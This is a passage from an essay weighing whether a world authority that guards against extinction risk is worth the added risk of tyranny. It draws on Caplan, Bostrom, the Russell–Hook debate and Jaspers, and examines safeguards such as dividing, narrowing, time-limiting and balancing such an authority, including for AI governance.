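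People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about the authority. Someone who thinks almost any human life is worth living will put *d* well below 1, while someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering may put it far above 1. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. *d* also depends on how long the tyranny lasts. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a tyranny that ends after 1,000 years takes up a thousandth of that time.

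On Caplan's estimates, a world government would have to reduce extinction risk by much more than in the example. He puts the risk of tyranny almost 25 percentage points higher under a single government than in a world whose number of countries never falls. If *d* is 0.9, that government would have to remove about 22 points of extinction risk over the same 1,000 years. The choice therefore depends as much on the danger without a world government as on the danger it would create. Someone who puts extinction risk at 1 per cent per century should reject a world government, since the total risk over ten centuries is less than 10 per cent. But if the risk stayed at Ord's one in six per century, or 84 per cent over the whole period, a world government that cut it to 9 per cent per century would just be worthwhile. Ord's figure includes catastrophes other than extinction, so this calculation favours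 the world government.

The formula doesn't count any freedom lost under an authority that behaves well. In the first example, with *d* at 0.9, the authority would no longer be worthwhile if ordinary rules and inspections made a free future even 3 per cent less valuable.

A tyranny might also protect people badly. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news, which helps explain how Stalin could ignore overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. The same regimes can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as when Stalin quickly got his atomic bomb. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression may enlarge Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the would-be destroyers of civilisation whom surveillance is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The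 Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel isn't evidence of how common such people are, but a government that relies on terror will probably make some determined enemies.

### Russell, Hook and Jaspers

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued over much the same choice in 1958. Russell wanted controlled nuclear disarmament by both sides, but he thought the West should disarm alone if the Soviet Union refused. Christianity Today, which was hostile to this view, quoted Time magazine's summary of it, which said that disarmament would probably bring Communist domination, but that domination was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. Hook attacked Russell's position in the magazine The New Leader in April. Russell replied in May, and the two exchanged further articles until July.

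Suppose unilateral disarmament would make Soviet rule over the world certain and remove all risk of extinction through war. Disarming is then worthwhile if that risk is greater than *d*, the fraction of the value of humanity's future that would be lost under Soviet rule. Russell and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament believed that nuclear annihilation was certain if nothing changed, and *Quick and the Dead*, a contemporary article, describes the Soviet dominance they were willing to risk as temporary. If that dominance would have destroyed a tenth of the future's value, a risk of extinction above 10 per cent would have been enough to justify disarming.

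Hook disputed almost every part of this. Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives, since the balance of terror might last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He warned that the West might surrender and still end up "both Red and Dead". He also doubted that a nuclear war would end all life and, above all, that Soviet rule would be temporary. He pointed out that the resistance to Hitler could count on countries that were still free, but a government with the only nuclear weapons could order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. In the formula's terms, Hook thought that unilateral disarmament would reduce extinction risk less than Russell believed, and that *d* was much higher.

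Later events partly support both men. The Soviet Union lasted only another 33 years, as Russell might have hoped. But it had richer and freer neighbours, and a Soviet world government would have had none. If Caplan is right about why the Soviet Union fell, its collapse does little to support Russell's confidence that worldwide Soviet rule would have been temporary. The balance of terror also lasted without a nuclear war, as Hook had thought possible. That doesn't prove the odds were good, since by Kennedy's own estimate the world came close to nuclear war in 1962.

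The German philosopher Karl Jaspers treated the atomic bomb and totalitarian rule as comparable evils. In a 1956 radio speech, described by Andren, he cited the wars in Korea and Indochina as proof that atomic weapons had not ended war. He developed his argument in a book on the bomb and the future of mankind, reasoning that the bomb could end human life and totalitarian rule could end everything that makes it worth living. He therefore refused to recommend accepting one to escape the other. Bouvier (2024), in *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers ?*, presents this dilemma, which Jaspers shared with Hannah Arendt, as a choice between fear of the bomb and fear of hell.

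If the two evils are equally bad, *d* is 1 and only the probabilities matter. The authority in the example would then be worthwhile, because it lowers the risk of one evil by 5 points and raises the risk of the other by 3. Jaspers made no such calculation, but hoped that facing both dangers would change how people think and lead them to a way of avoiding both. *Nuclear existentialism*, a survey of thinkers who responded to the bomb in this way, finds that they came to treat fear of the apocalypse as a necessary step towards human freedom. This view gives people a reason not to despair, but it doesn't help a government decide which treaty to sign.

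### Who speaks for humanity

A national government can misuse the fear of extinction without becoming a world state. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) examine what happens when people describe existential risks as threats to national security. They were responding to Sears, who regretted that great powers so rarely treat a danger to humanity as a security emergency. Hobson and Corry accept that treating it as one could produce collective action. But doing so would also make exceptional measures seem legitimate, and they ask who would choose those measures.

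Hobson and Corry see two dangers in particular. The first is that emergency measures could expand without limit. States have traditionally used security measures against direct, immediate threats, such as a hostile army. A risk is only a possible future harm, and its causes can include ordinary research or the spread of knowledge. If governments may use emergency measures against every condition that makes a catastrophe possible, they have no clear point at which to stop. The second danger is that somebody has to speak on behalf of "humanity". Powerful states have often described their own interests as those of humanity or civilisation, and Hobson and Corry fear that existential security could become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. Cremer and Kemp make a related complaint about whose values define existential risk.

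Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they don't show that talk of existential risk has yet given anyone new powers. The history of emergency powers suggests what could happen:

- Germany's president suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of February 1933. The decree remained in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.
- Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 and kept it for more than 30 years.
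- Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 because of the war, and abolished them only in 1952, after officials had found many peacetime uses for them.
- President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

These cases are well known partly because the powers lasted so long, so they don't show what usually happens. Most of the temporary provisions of Britain's Coronavirus Act, for example, expired on schedule in March 2022. The long-lasting powers also differ greatly in how much harm they did. The American emergency mainly supports economic sanctions, while the German decree helped create a dictatorship. In each case, though, officials who held a power could find new reasons to keep it.

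An authority created to prevent extinction could always use that danger to justify extraordinary powers, as would-be despots usually use a foreign enemy. This weakens a suggestion by a reader who commented on Caplan's summary of his argument at Econlib (2005) that a world federation would be safer because it would have no foreign enemy. The authority could claim that any weakening of its powers would cause the next catastrophe, and nobody could easily prove it wrong, because years without a catastrophe might show either that the danger had been exaggerated or that the authority was working.

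Caplan notes that totalitarians have typically claimed that the world faces a grave evil that people must fight by any means necessary. He concludes that preventing totalitarianism may conflict with preventing other global catastrophes, and that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for a world government. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without drastic action. But people have to judge whether drastic action is necessary before the catastrophe happens, often with advice from those who would run the new authority.

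### Whether safeguards would hold

#### Dividing the authority

Deudney's proposal to divide control of the most destructive weapons would force an aspiring dictator to capture several bodies instead of one. With two bodies, for example, one would monitor laboratories and weapons, and the other would decide what to do about violations. The monitors would have no forces of their own, and the enforcers could act only on evidence from the monitors.

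The second body also makes protection less reliable, because it may refuse to approve something necessary. Suppose that with a second body, the authority in the example removes 4 points of extinction risk instead of 5, and adds 1.5 points of tyranny risk instead of 3. Even if tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, the authority now passes, because the added tyranny risk is equivalent to 3 points of extinction risk, which is less than the 4 points removed. It failed with a single body because the added tyranny risk was equivalent to 6 points and only 5 were removed.

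Dividing the authority between two bodies protects against capture only if one can fail without the other. If a single country pays for both, or both rely on the same company's AI systems, one takeover might capture both. In the worst case, the division would make the authority slower to prevent a disaster without making it safer from capture. Each body would need its own funding, staff, and means of checking what the AI systems were doing. They would also need different ways of choosing their leaders, so that one election or crisis couldn't change the leadership of both.

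#### Keeping the mandate narrow

An authority that controls one technology is, in theory, less dangerous than one that controls everything. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a national version of such a limited authority, which Amodei proposed in June 2026. A government could block or reverse the release of a powerful AI model if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and officials couldn't use it to ban a model for its political opinions.

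Even this mandate is open-ended, because much AI research could speed up progress in one of the other three areas. Caplan suggests that a narrow body, such as a world environmental agency, with enough power to do its job would affect so much of the economy that it would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. Somin adds that voters are less likely to notice an institution that becomes a world government without calling itself one.

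A body's practical powers matter more than what its charter allows. An agency that could switch off any data centre in the world could use that power to punish a hostile government or newspaper, even if its charter forbade this. If it could only report violations, and each state controlled the switches for its own data centres, the agency would have little power to abuse, but it couldn't stop a state that refused to comply.

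#### Making the power expire

A time limit gives an authority fewer years in which to become a dictatorship. At Somin's rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of this is 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century. A time limit is most useful if the danger is also temporary, as it might be if researchers learned to control advanced AI. If the danger is permanent, letting the authority expire also ends the protection.

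Legislatures often renew powers they meant to be temporary. In 2001 the US Congress gave investigators wider access to business records in terrorism cases, and set the power to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, and the National Security Agency used it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. The power lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to agree on another extension. Because the power had a time limit, Congress had to keep debating it, and it could end without a majority voting against it.

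An expiry date is much harder to enforce against an authority that controls the most powerful weapons or AI systems. Congress could let a surveillance law lapse because the agencies still obeyed the courts. If a world authority refused to dissolve, no higher court would have the forces to compel it. Founders could guard against this by leaving the decisive equipment with the member states, so that the authority lost its powers unless those states actively renewed them. They could also require developers to train the authority's AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, although somebody would then have to prevent its leaders from retraining the systems.

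#### Keeping rivals

Caplan's remedy is to preserve competition between governments, but this conflicts with Bostrom's argument for an authority that covers everyone. If everyone lives under one government, there are no outsiders to show that a better life is possible, take in refugees or help overthrow a tyrant.

The conflict is less severe if the authority is universal but covers only one danger. Every country could accept inspectors in its biological laboratories and still keep its own elections, newspapers, army and borders. People could compare countries and move between them, and an official who lost faith in one system would still know of others. This would keep most of what Caplan and Somin value about having many governments. It offers much less protection against tyranny if the dangerous technology is AI that could replace armies and officials, because whoever controls the AI may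 not need to control anything else.
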